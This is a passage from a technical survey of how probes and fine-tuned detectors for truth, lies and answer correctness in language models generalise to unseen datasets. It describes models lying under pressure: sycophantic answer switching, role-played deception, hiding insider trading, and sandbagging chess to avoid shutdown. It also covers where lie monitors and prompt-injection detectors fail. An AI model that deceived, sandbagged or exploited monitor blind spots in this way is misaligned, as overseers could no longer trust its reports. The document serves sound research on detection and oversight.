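On affirmative statements, the probe's score is (a² + b²)t, and the probe works perfectly. On negated statements, c equals −t, so the score becomes (a² − b²)t. The probe still works if truth is the stronger feature, performs at chance if the two are equally strong, and ranks every pair in the wrong order if association is stronger. Training on both kinds of statement makes c unrelated to t, so the probe picks up only the truth direction.

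The relationship between two datasets' truth directions can change with the model and the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they shared a direction. In the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and aligned later still.

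An informal comparison in 2024 applied the method to many more pairs of training and test datasets, using Llama-2-13b-chat. It trained probes with eight fitting methods on 18 datasets at ten layers, which gave about 1,500 probes and 25,000 evaluations. From the 13th layer onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The probe that generalized best recovered an average of 92.8%. It was a difference-in-means probe fitted at layer 21 on a dataset about the categories of encyclopedia entries.

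Recovered accuracy gives credit for guessing, as explained earlier, and most of these tests only checked whether the right answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question. The best probe was also chosen using validation questions from the same 18 datasets, so its 92.8% does not estimate how well it would do on a new dataset. The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers, and the matrix shows, though the averages do not, that transfer was better between datasets from the same paper, which also shared a style of prompt.

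### Truth types and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports one of the most careful of the recent matrices, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its sources include five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a valid inference;
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
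- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

The researchers added two kinds of lie, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with the biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They labelled the reply a lie when the model switched from its first answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the same user preferred the model's first answer. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and supplied true and false statements as its replies. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

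Every probe did well within its own dataset. Probes fitted on any one of the five truth types transferred well to the others but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Probes fitted on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the truth types. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The reversed scores partly reflect the labels. Labels in the expectation-inverted data are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectation would score near 1. The observed 0.55 is close to neither, so the instruction to act dishonestly must have changed the activations in a more complicated way. Someone who wants to detect false statements rather than broken expectations might also reject these labels.

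The labels in the sycophancy test are valid only if the model still represents its first answer as correct after reading the expert's biography. If the biography changed the model's internal estimate as well as its answer, a truth probe that gave the new answer a high score would be working as intended. The researchers tried to limit this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had been confident or, in another version, only those it had first answered correctly. Both versions gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the biography changed the model's estimate but doesn't rule it out.

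A model's training also affects how well probes transfer. The researchers fitted probes on factual truth types and tested them on sycophantic lies, in both chat models and the base models they came from. AUROC was lower in the chat version than in the base version, at 0.62 against 0.74 for the 70B Llama model and 0.59 against 0.74 for the 8B. They conclude that chat training moves a model's representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood. In the Qwen models, the alignment between these representations fell in the same way only when the researchers fitted the probes with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small.

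When the researchers trained one probe on the truth types and both kinds of lie together, it performed about as well on every dataset as the best probe trained on a single source. They take this as proof that general truth directions exist even where probes fail to transfer between pairs of datasets.

### Right and wrong answers across tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers, and fitted probes to predict whether an answer was right. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which mostly require recall of general facts. They transferred poorly to and from the biology questions and the mathematics problems.

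"Orthogonal" in the title refers to the angles between the probes' directions, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well to each other. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for a cutoff of 0.5, since two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of the main model's activations would almost never have a similarity above 0.06. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, with a p-value of about 0.00004. The correlation would have that p-value if the 42 transfers were independent, but they come from only seven datasets.

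*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found smaller overlaps in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its three directions came from general science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. Probes can still transfer when their directions are nearly at right angles. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most pairs of sources had a cosine similarity close to zero, including pairs that transferred well. For example, the probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. The activations varied along fewer than about 100 effective directions out of 8,192, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly affect any score.

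Azizian and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would help. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and it still did worse when they replaced the linear probe with a larger network of 16 specialised probes. They then fitted a probe on the seventh task's own labels but restricted it to combinations of the directions from the other six tasks. This probe also did worse than an unrestricted one.

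Because the probes did not transfer reliably, Azizian and colleagues tested whether a stricter threshold could keep them from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on a task left out of training. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in a fifth of cases. Setting the threshold by treating the training tasks as a sample of possible tasks cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

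Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, obtained better transfer, on four question-answering datasets. Their detector does not use the activations directly. At every layer, it converts three internal signals into probabilities over the model's next token and records only how spread out those probabilities are. The idea is that a model's computation tends to settle on a next token less cleanly when the answer is a hallucination. The off-diagonal means for the three methods they compared were:

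| Method | What the classifier receives | Off-diagonal mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | Spread of next-token probabilities at each layer | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | Statistics on how each layer updates the activations | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method | Activations from selected layers | 0.678 |

TriLens had the highest score in all 12 transfers, but its average advantage over ICR Probe was slightly smaller in transfer (0.110) than when training and test data came from the same dataset (0.121). It is a better detector overall, but the matrix gives little reason to think that its score falls less under a shift. All four datasets consist of English questions with short factual answers, and Yang and colleagues decline to treat the result as evidence of universal generalisation.

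### Small models on deception datasets

The worst average comes from an August 2026 test on three sets of replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had written while playing a role, hiding insider trading, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes were trained to separate the deceptive replies from the honest ones, using the activations of five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters) as they processed the text. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfers from one dataset to another, it was 0.468.

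Probes fitted on role-playing and tested on sandbagging gave reversed rankings in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Chance variation in the examples is very unlikely to explain this, since the standard errors were below 0.02. But all five results come from the same pair of datasets, so a quirk of either one would affect them all. The 30 transfers cover only six combinations of source and target. Leaving out the reversed combination raises the mean AUROC to 0.52, which is still close to chance.

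The sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions, while the role-playing replies are free text. Probes fitted and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even in the smallest model, so some simple feature of the replies may reveal the label.

### Why the results differ

| Matrix | What the labels mark | Who wrote the scored text | Layer | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Right answers | Experimenters | Last | Close to scores without transfer |
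| Marks and Tegmark | True statements | Mostly templates | Chosen by intervening on activations | Good in larger models |
| Comparison of 2024 | Right answers, true statements | Experimenters | Ten tried | Often good |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own right answers | The tested model | Last, and three-quarters of the way up | Good only between similar tasks |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | True statements, honest replies | Another model, or the tested model | Chosen by transfer scores | Good among truth types, poor to both kinds of lie |
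| Yang and colleagues | Supported answers | Text supplied to the model | All | Fairly good |
| Test of August 2026 | Deceptive replies | A larger model | Fixed at 27.5% of depth | Chance on average |

Similarity between datasets explains a good part of the disagreement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, four of the five truth types were built the same way. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims and their negations, and each claim served as a reply to "Please tell me a fact." Transfer among those four therefore mainly tests generalization across topics. The ethical type also transferred well despite its different format, so the shared procedure can't fully explain the good transfer. In Azizian and colleagues' matrix, transfer was good only within a group of similar tasks, and in the 2024 comparison it tended to be better between datasets from the same paper.

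The labels also mean different things. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth or falsity their models had very likely learned, and they explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers, many of which were wrong because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, the model may represent its wrong answer as true. To detect the mistake, a probe has to pick up something like the model's uncertainty, and the signs of uncertainty may well differ between arithmetic and questions about dates. A model could therefore have a general direction for statements it represents as true even if probes transfer poorly between those tasks.

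Evidence on model size is mixed. The improvement that Marks and Tegmark found came from one model family and simple statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found a similar pattern in its 8B and 70B models, and in *Correctness Is a Direction* the 8B Llama model had the most separate directions of the five models. In the August 2026 test, scores within the role-playing dataset rose with Llama model size, from 0.863 at 1B to 0.936 at 8B, but the 8B model also had the most strongly reversed transfer to sandbagging. The small-model results don't rule out better transfer in a 70B model reading its own replies.

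The choice of layer favours some of the good results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports transfer among the truth types at layer 33 of 80, which was chosen because it gave high transfer scores among those same types. Scores on the two kinds of lie were not used in the choice, so the poor results there may partly reflect a layer chosen for a different purpose. Azizian and colleagues avoided this selection by setting their layers in advance, but they tried only the last layer and one at 75% of depth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the layers that worked best across truth types were in the middle of the network.

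Any two of these studies differ in more than one of these respects. The matrices with the poorest transfer came from small models and layers fixed in advance, but also from more varied tasks and model-generated answers. The comparison of base and chat models is better evidence about cause because the researchers kept the statements and the layer the same.

### What a matrix cannot show

A low score shows that a probe failed on a particular test dataset, but not why. The role-playing and sandbagging datasets differ in format, length, subject and reason for deceiving, and any of these differences could have reversed the ranking. Adding more datasets to the matrix would reveal more such failures, but each new dataset would also differ from the others in several ways. Finding the cause requires pairs of datasets that differ in only one property.

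A probe can also score well on a new dataset without detecting truth. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe on text that had nothing to do with facts, labeled by whether the last token was a likely or an unlikely continuation. The probe was accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where false statements are the more probable text. Without such datasets in the matrix, it would have looked like a general truth probe.

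Low transfer scores also don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. Many directions may separate the true and false statements in one dataset, and fitting picks one. If the model represents both general truth and a feature specific to the task, the probe will usually combine the two, and the task-specific part can make it transfer poorly. The same objection applies to the restricted probe of Azizian and colleagues. Combinations of six fitted directions do not match a probe made for the seventh task, but a shared direction could lie outside those combinations.

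Researchers usually look for a domain-general direction by training one probe on several tasks together, but a successful probe could be using either one shared direction or a combination of task-specific ones. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks and found it only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Adding the weights of the seven task-specific probes worked about as well as joint training. They reason that directions with much overlap would have interfered when added, and conclude that the tasks use separate directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a similar success with joint training but concludes that a domain-general direction exists, though it allows that probes may form this direction by adding several specific ones.

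The distinction matters mainly for domains without labels, since the joint probe works in either case when labels from every domain are available. A direction that the model uses for truth in general could carry over to a new kind of lie, but a sum of seven domain-specific directions would not help with an eighth domain. Joint training can't show which kind of direction the probe has found because, apart from a few extra benchmarks, the probe is tested only on domains it was trained on.

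## Holding out whole datasets and kinds of lie

Researchers can test a jointly trained probe on an unfamiliar domain by leaving one dataset out of its training data and testing the probe on that dataset. The probe still learns from varied examples, as it would in practice.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Suppose that a tester has K labelled datasets, D₁ to D_K. For each dataset Dᵢ, the tester fits a new probe f₋ᵢ on the other K − 1 datasets and computes

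scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where M is a metric such as AUROC. This procedure, leave-one-dataset-out, gives K scores. Testers either average them or pool all the predictions and compute one score.

A transfer matrix on the same data shows how well a probe trained on each dataset alone works on the others. Leave-one-dataset-out shows how well a probe trained on all the other datasets works on a new one, which is closer to a developer's situation. But its scores are far from independent, because with 17 datasets, any two probes share 15 of their 16 training datasets.

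The procedure comes from domain generalisation, a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on data from several "domains", such as hospitals or drawing styles, and test it on a new one. *When Benchmarks Lie* treats each dataset as a domain, and cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) and Koh and colleagues (2021) as precedents for leaving out one domain at a time.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell brought this design to truth probes by training a small neural network called SAPLMA on five topics and testing it on a sixth. A new topic changes the facts and vocabulary but leaves the form of the statements much the same, so the test did not cover negation. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes did not generalise to negated statements.

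### How far random splits mislead

Some of the clearest measurements come from a related task, detecting malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* combines 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. The malicious ones include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an AI agent processes, such as an email). The probe is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

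Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the datasets together, splits them into five parts and tests on each part in turn. It gave an AUROC of 0.996. Test sets published with six of the datasets gave 0.997, but they were no more informative than the random split because they came from the same sources as the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out, which tests on a dataset excluded from training, gave 0.912. In three other language models, cross-validation also gave more than 0.99, while leave-one-dataset-out gave between 0.829 and 0.920.

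The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On SafeGuard, a mixture of benign and malicious prompts, accuracy was 97.9% when the probe had been trained on other SafeGuard prompts and 96.7% when it had not. On another mixed dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On a corpus of ordinary Enron business emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Part of the explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets. Of the 17 datasets left after merging two very similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so the source of any prompt in these 11 datasets reveals its label. A separate classifier could identify the source from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Truth datasets usually contain both true and false statements, so this shortcut is less useful to a truth probe. But on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign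 prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out than in cross-validation. That difference is probably more relevant to truth probes than the overall drop in AUROC.

The AUROC of 0.912 also needs careful interpretation because it pools scores from 17 different probes. Some of the drop may come from differences in scale between the probes rather than poor ranking within a dataset. Pooling is necessary for datasets with a single class, since AUROC requires both classes. Within the six datasets with both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

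David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five kinds of probe. It is not an independent replication, since Fomin also wrote *When Benchmarks Lie* and many of the datasets are the same. In cross-validation, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998. These are the results on held-out datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC, 7 mixed datasets | Pooled AUROC, same 7 | Accuracy at threshold 0.5, all datasets |
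|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Small network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Small network, attention-weighted tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Small network, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The best mean AUROC is 0.918, but the linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.814. A different method scores best in each column. The small network that averages over all tokens has a respectable mean AUROC but the worst pooled AUROC. This suggests it ranks prompts reasonably well within each dataset but scores the datasets on different scales.

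The choice of held-out dataset mattered more than the choice of probe. Overall accuracy differed by less than five points between the five probe designs, while the standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was between 25 and 30 points. On a dataset of benign conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, all five probes flagged nearly every conversation as malicious and scored below 3%. On a dataset of injections delivered through tools, the linear probe detected the most attacks and the probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens detected the fewest.

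A poorly placed threshold cannot explain all of this. David and colleagues also reset the threshold on each mixed dataset so that the linear probe flagged 1% of its benign prompts. Average recall was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. Recall rose to 47.2% when they read the activations after a fixed piece of text appended to the user's message.

*When Benchmarks Lie* tried seven standard methods for improving its probes, including reweighting the datasets and penalising features that identify them, but these changed held-out accuracy by only −1.75 to +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets apparently also help separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

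Leaving datasets out can also help to find suspicious features. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features of which few are active at once, and fitted a linear probe to those features. For feature j, it compared the weight wⱼ in the full probe with the weight after leaving out each dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight, while a negative value means the weight changes sign when some dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5. But setting all 14 to zero lowered average AUROC by only 0.1 points, so this analysis does not show that they cause the gap.

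A leave-one-dataset-out score depends on which datasets the tester has collected. If the datasets were built the same way, the held-out one will resemble the training data and the score will be too high. In the prompt-attack collection, 10.5% of examples had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and all of these examples were benign. The score can also be too low if one of the datasets is more unusual than anything the probe will be used on.

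### Leaving out a whole category

Datasets with different names can have similar contents. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests and produce similar activations, and a probe tested on one has usually been trained on the other. Leave-one-category-out keeps both out of training by grouping datasets by a property, such as the type of attack, and fitting a probe without any dataset in the group.

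*When Benchmarks Lie* compares the two procedures, using the same activations:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, leaving out the category lowered accuracy by a further 2.6 points, most noticeably for harmful requests. But on one dataset of injections in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out of training, so training on more data of the same nominal type had made the probe worse.

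The testers chose the categories, which may not match what makes a prompt hard for the probe. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, accuracy was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, although both are in the same category. A tester who held out only AdvBench would have concluded that the probe handles harmful requests well.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well a detector would do on a new collection of attacks, while leave-one-category-out testing estimates this for a new type of attack. For lie detection, new types are the greater worry, since a model may lie for a reason the developers never thought to include in their data.

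### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) held out half of their kinds of lie at once in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog in August 2026. Their detectors are whole language models from the Gemma 3 family rather than probes. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) these models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie.

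They built 12 settings that pressured open models to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In some settings, the model denied facts about a client while acting as a press representative. In others, it chose a bad chess move after reading that it would be shut down if it played too well, or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. In one setting, the researchers showed the model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong one. They counted the model's explanation as a lie if it chose the starred answer and gave a subject-matter reason without mentioning the star.

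To label the examples, the researchers asked the model a question neutrally to record its belief, asked again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed each candidate with full information about the setting and changed about 25% of the labels, or 46% in a setting where a model judges statements presented as its own. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on up to ten examples of each kind, and the two agreed on between 60% and 100% of them.

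Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On the half that were held out, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model whether the transcript contained a lie. Most of the gain on familiar lies came within the first 400 training examples, and neither further training nor combining more kinds of lie closed the gap.

Some detectors transferred to other kinds of lie. One trained on cases where a model denied being able to interpret ASCII art also detected deliberately bad chess, and training on one form of sycophancy helped with others. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did, so the average of 0.70 to 0.75 depends heavily on which kinds of lie fall in which half.

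Random label errors are probably too rare to explain why AUROC falls from 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie to between 0.70 and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. If a share e of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 1 − e. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore limits random errors on familiar kinds to about 5%, which is far too few to explain the drop if unfamiliar kinds have similar error rates. Systematic errors could explain it. If the labels treat most changes of answer after a user's hint as lies, a detector can learn that rule perfectly, but the rule will be useless for chess.

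In prompted baselines, a model receives a question about the transcript but no extra training. Gemma-3-27B's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, higher than the fine-tuned Gemma detectors scored even on familiar lies. Models also detected lies better when the transcript was presented as another AI's than when they were asked "Did you lie?" about their own replies.

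The large model's high score suggests that much of the evidence was in the transcripts. In one set of debates, for instance, the system prompt told the model to lie, which is obvious to any monitor that can read the prompt. Such data is of little use for testing whether a monitor can detect lies that leave no trace in the text, which are a main reason for wanting probes. The failure to generalise may also be specific to fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues limit their conclusion to that method and allow that activation-based methods could do better, though they expect those to have generalisation problems of their own.

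### ProbeDrift

Leaving out a dataset or a kind of lie gives one step away from the training data. Stacey and colleagues wanted to know what happens at several distances, so they built ProbeDrift, a test suite with five settings, and trained more than 2,000 probes on it. The probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Every training set has 1,800 examples, and only its contents change. When the target is SciQ, a set of science questions, they are:

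- in-distribution: 1,800 other SciQ questions;
- leave-one-out: 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, six of questions and three of texts to summarise;
- one dataset, same task: 1,800 medical questions;
- several datasets, different task: 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets;
- one dataset, different task: 1,800 dialogues to summarise.

Three of the suite's six target datasets require short answers, averaging about two words, and the other three require long ones, averaging 37 words. The researchers marked answers mainly with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees factually with a reference. They scored the probes by Prediction-Rejection Ratio, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

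The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small network. Uhead uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. SATMD measures how far the activations are from those of training examples, and HUQ-SATMD combines that distance with the probability of the answer. The baseline ranks answers by the probability the model gave to the whole answer as it wrote it, with no probe or training.

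| Method | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | | | | |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
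| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Long answers** | | | | | |
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the best probes beat the baseline by only 0.06 even with training data from the target dataset. Without such data, only HUQ-SATMD beat the baseline, by just 0.02 and only under leave-one-out. In Gemma-2-9B, no method did. Testing at one distance from the training data is not enough, since HUQ-SATMD's score fell from 0.59 to −0.14 when the training data was a single set of medical questions.

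This baseline may not work as well for lie detection. A model that doesn't know an answer often spreads its probability over several guesses, so a low probability is a useful sign of ignorance. There is no obvious reason why a deliberate lie should have a low probability. The results show that, on short answers, these probes added little to a signal of error that is available without them. They don't show that probes are unnecessary for catching lies.

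On long answers, however, the baseline was at chance, and so were nearly all the probes when tested outside their own dataset. Stacey and colleagues also tested probes by Obeso and colleagues, which were trained on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and other details in long texts. These probes were designed to judge single details but here had to judge whole answers, and they scored −0.02 on average over the three long-answer datasets.

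Some of this failure comes from how the answers were marked. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with long answers, middle-layer probes had ratios of 0.39 in-distribution, 0.04 under leave-one-out and 0.19 with a different task when AlignScore marked the answers for both training and testing. When GPT-5 marked both, the ratios were 0.69, 0.31 and 0.46. But probes trained on GPT-5's marks were close to chance when AlignScore marked the test answers. The two methods evidently measure different things in long answers. In a small check by one of the researchers, both agreed well with human preferences on short answers but much less well on summaries.

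Linear probes still worked when the researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained the relevant information under these shifts, but their relation to correctness changed.

### Choices that a random split hardly notices

The choice of layer and tokens made little difference in-distribution and much more difference elsewhere. These averages cover six language models and three datasets:

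| What SAPLMA reads | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Averaging the tokens and taking the last one perform equally well under leave-one-out, but averaging is more than twice as good when the training data come from a different task. The advantage of middle layers held in most of the models, though somewhat later layers were better in Qwen-2.5-3B.

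More elaborate probes did not help. With the same middle-layer activations, attention-based networks and deeper or shallower versions of SAPLMA differed little under leave-one-out. The exceptions were linear probes fitted with an exact formula, which did clearly worse than those trained by gradient descent. Quadrupling the training data brought small, inconsistent gains. SAPLMA, a simple method from 2023, was still among the strongest out of distribution when it used activations from the right layer.

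Stacey and colleagues used their findings to build a hybrid that relies on a SAPLMA probe only for familiar inputs. It ranks each new example by how far its activations lie from the training data. For the closest examples, it weights the probe and the answer probability equally. The probe's weight shrinks with distance and reaches zero for any example farther out than half of the training examples. On short answers in Llama, the hybrid scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 under leave-one-out, both better than the baseline. In the three farther settings it scored 0.57, the same as the baseline, because it had in effect stopped using the probe. On long answers, where the probability is uninformative, it was at chance outside the training distribution.

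### Why earlier studies disagreed

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 16 papers on similar probes published since 2024. Three had no test outside the training distribution. Among the other 13, no two used the same combination of test datasets, and about half tested only one type of shift. Eight left out a strong supervised baseline, such as a simple probe on a middle layer, and six had no baseline based on the model's own probabilities.

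Seven of the 13 papers reported that their method beat every baseline on average under a shift, but none of the seven included both kinds of baseline. Their claims may all be correct as stated, but ProbeDrift's results suggest that a new method is most likely to lose to these two kinds of baseline. The survey also found that positive claims were more common when the test data was synthetic.

The researchers make five recommendations for later work:

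- compare any new probe with answer probability and with a small network on a middle layer;
- test both near and far shifts;
- reuse the test sets of earlier papers instead of building new ones;
- include long answers as well as short ones;
- publish the failures.

ProbeDrift has its own confounds, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A change of task also changes the subject, difficulty and length of the answers. The diversity of the training data varies too. For middle-layer SAPLMA on short answers, training on one dataset from the same task gave 0.26, while training on several datasets from a different task gave 0.35. The 1,800 same-task examples all came from one medical collection with long answers, although training on questions should be the easier case for a probe that will judge answers to questions. The five settings therefore can't be placed on a single scale of distance.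 The language models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

### Choosing settings without target data

Fitting a probe does not determine which layer or token to read, how strongly to regularise, or where to put the threshold. If testers choose these by looking at the held-out dataset, they use information that a developer would not have, and the test no longer measures performance on unseen data. This is a form of leakage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, writing about image recognition in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), separate three ways of choosing:

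- Validation on the source: set aside part of each training dataset and keep the settings that score best there.
- Validation on an extra held-out dataset: leave out each training dataset in turn, keep the settings with the best average on the missing ones, then refit on all the training data.
- Validation on the target: keep the settings that score best on labelled examples from the target. The result shows at most what would be possible with perfect choices.

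Using an extra held-out dataset requires nesting one leave-one-dataset-out procedure inside another, which is feasible for linear probes. With ten datasets and 32 candidate layers, each target dataset requires nine fits per layer plus one final fit, for a total of 289 fits per target and 2,890 for the whole test.

Validation on the source data can identify some choices that also improve scores on the targets. In ProbeDrift's six-model averages, the middle layer had the highest in-distribution score as well, so a developer who knew nothing about the targets would have chosen it. Regularising an exactly solved linear probe with a penalty on large weights raised its score from 0.39 to 0.44 in-distribution and from 0.05 to 0.11 with a different task. But the in-distribution differences are small. The middle layer led the last layer by 0.04, little more than the variation between random seeds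 on a single dataset.

The source score is almost no help in choosing tokens. An extra held-out dataset would be no better if it were as close to the training data as in ProbeDrift's leave-one-out setting, because averaging had an advantage only when the task changed. A dataset held out for choosing settings therefore has to differ from the training data about as much as the real target will, which is hard to arrange when nobody has seen the target.

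Choosing a probe's settings by their accuracy on the target dataset can inflate the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports held-out accuracy for seven combinations of layer and token position on each of its 17 datasets. The study uses the last layer and the last token of the user's message throughout, which gives an average of 80.6% over the datasets. Picking the best of the seven combinations separately for each dataset would raise the average to 85.8% without improving the method. The study does not do this, but to compare language models it selects one layer and position per model by average held-out accuracy. This leak is milder because the same choice applies to all the datasets, and it would make the reported gaps slightly too small.

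Thresholds raise the same problem. David and colleagues keep theirs at 0.5 for every held-out dataset, because tuning it on each one would require target labels and would test the calibration step along with the probe. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best single threshold for the pooled held-out predictions was 0.01, which gave an F1 score of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5. A developer could also fairly look for a better threshold using only the training datasets, by leaving each one out in turn.

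Where some tuning on a target dataset is unavoidable, the tester can report results on that dataset separately. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of their hybrid, then reported results with and without it. Under leave-one-out in Llama, the hybrid scored 0.64 on SciQ and 0.59 on the other two short-answer datasets. The answer-probability baseline differed by only 0.01 between the same groups, so the hybrid's advantage was larger on the dataset used to choose it, although a single comparison could easily be due to chance. Their advice to reuse earlier test sets makes methods comparable, but it carries a similar risk over a longer period, because each new team can adjust its probe to datasets whose results are already public.

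## Suites of constructed shifts that change one thing on purpose

To find out why a probe fails on new data, testers can make the target data by changing one named property of the source data. The source and its altered copy form a paired shift.

### Three scores instead of one

Suppose a tester adds typing errors to a set of plain statements. Fitting and testing on both versions gives three useful AUROCs, shown here for two invented cases:

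| Fitted on | Tested on | Probe at fault | Language model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean statements | Clean statements | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean statements | Misspelt statements | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Misspelt statements | Misspelt statements | 0.95 | 0.62 |

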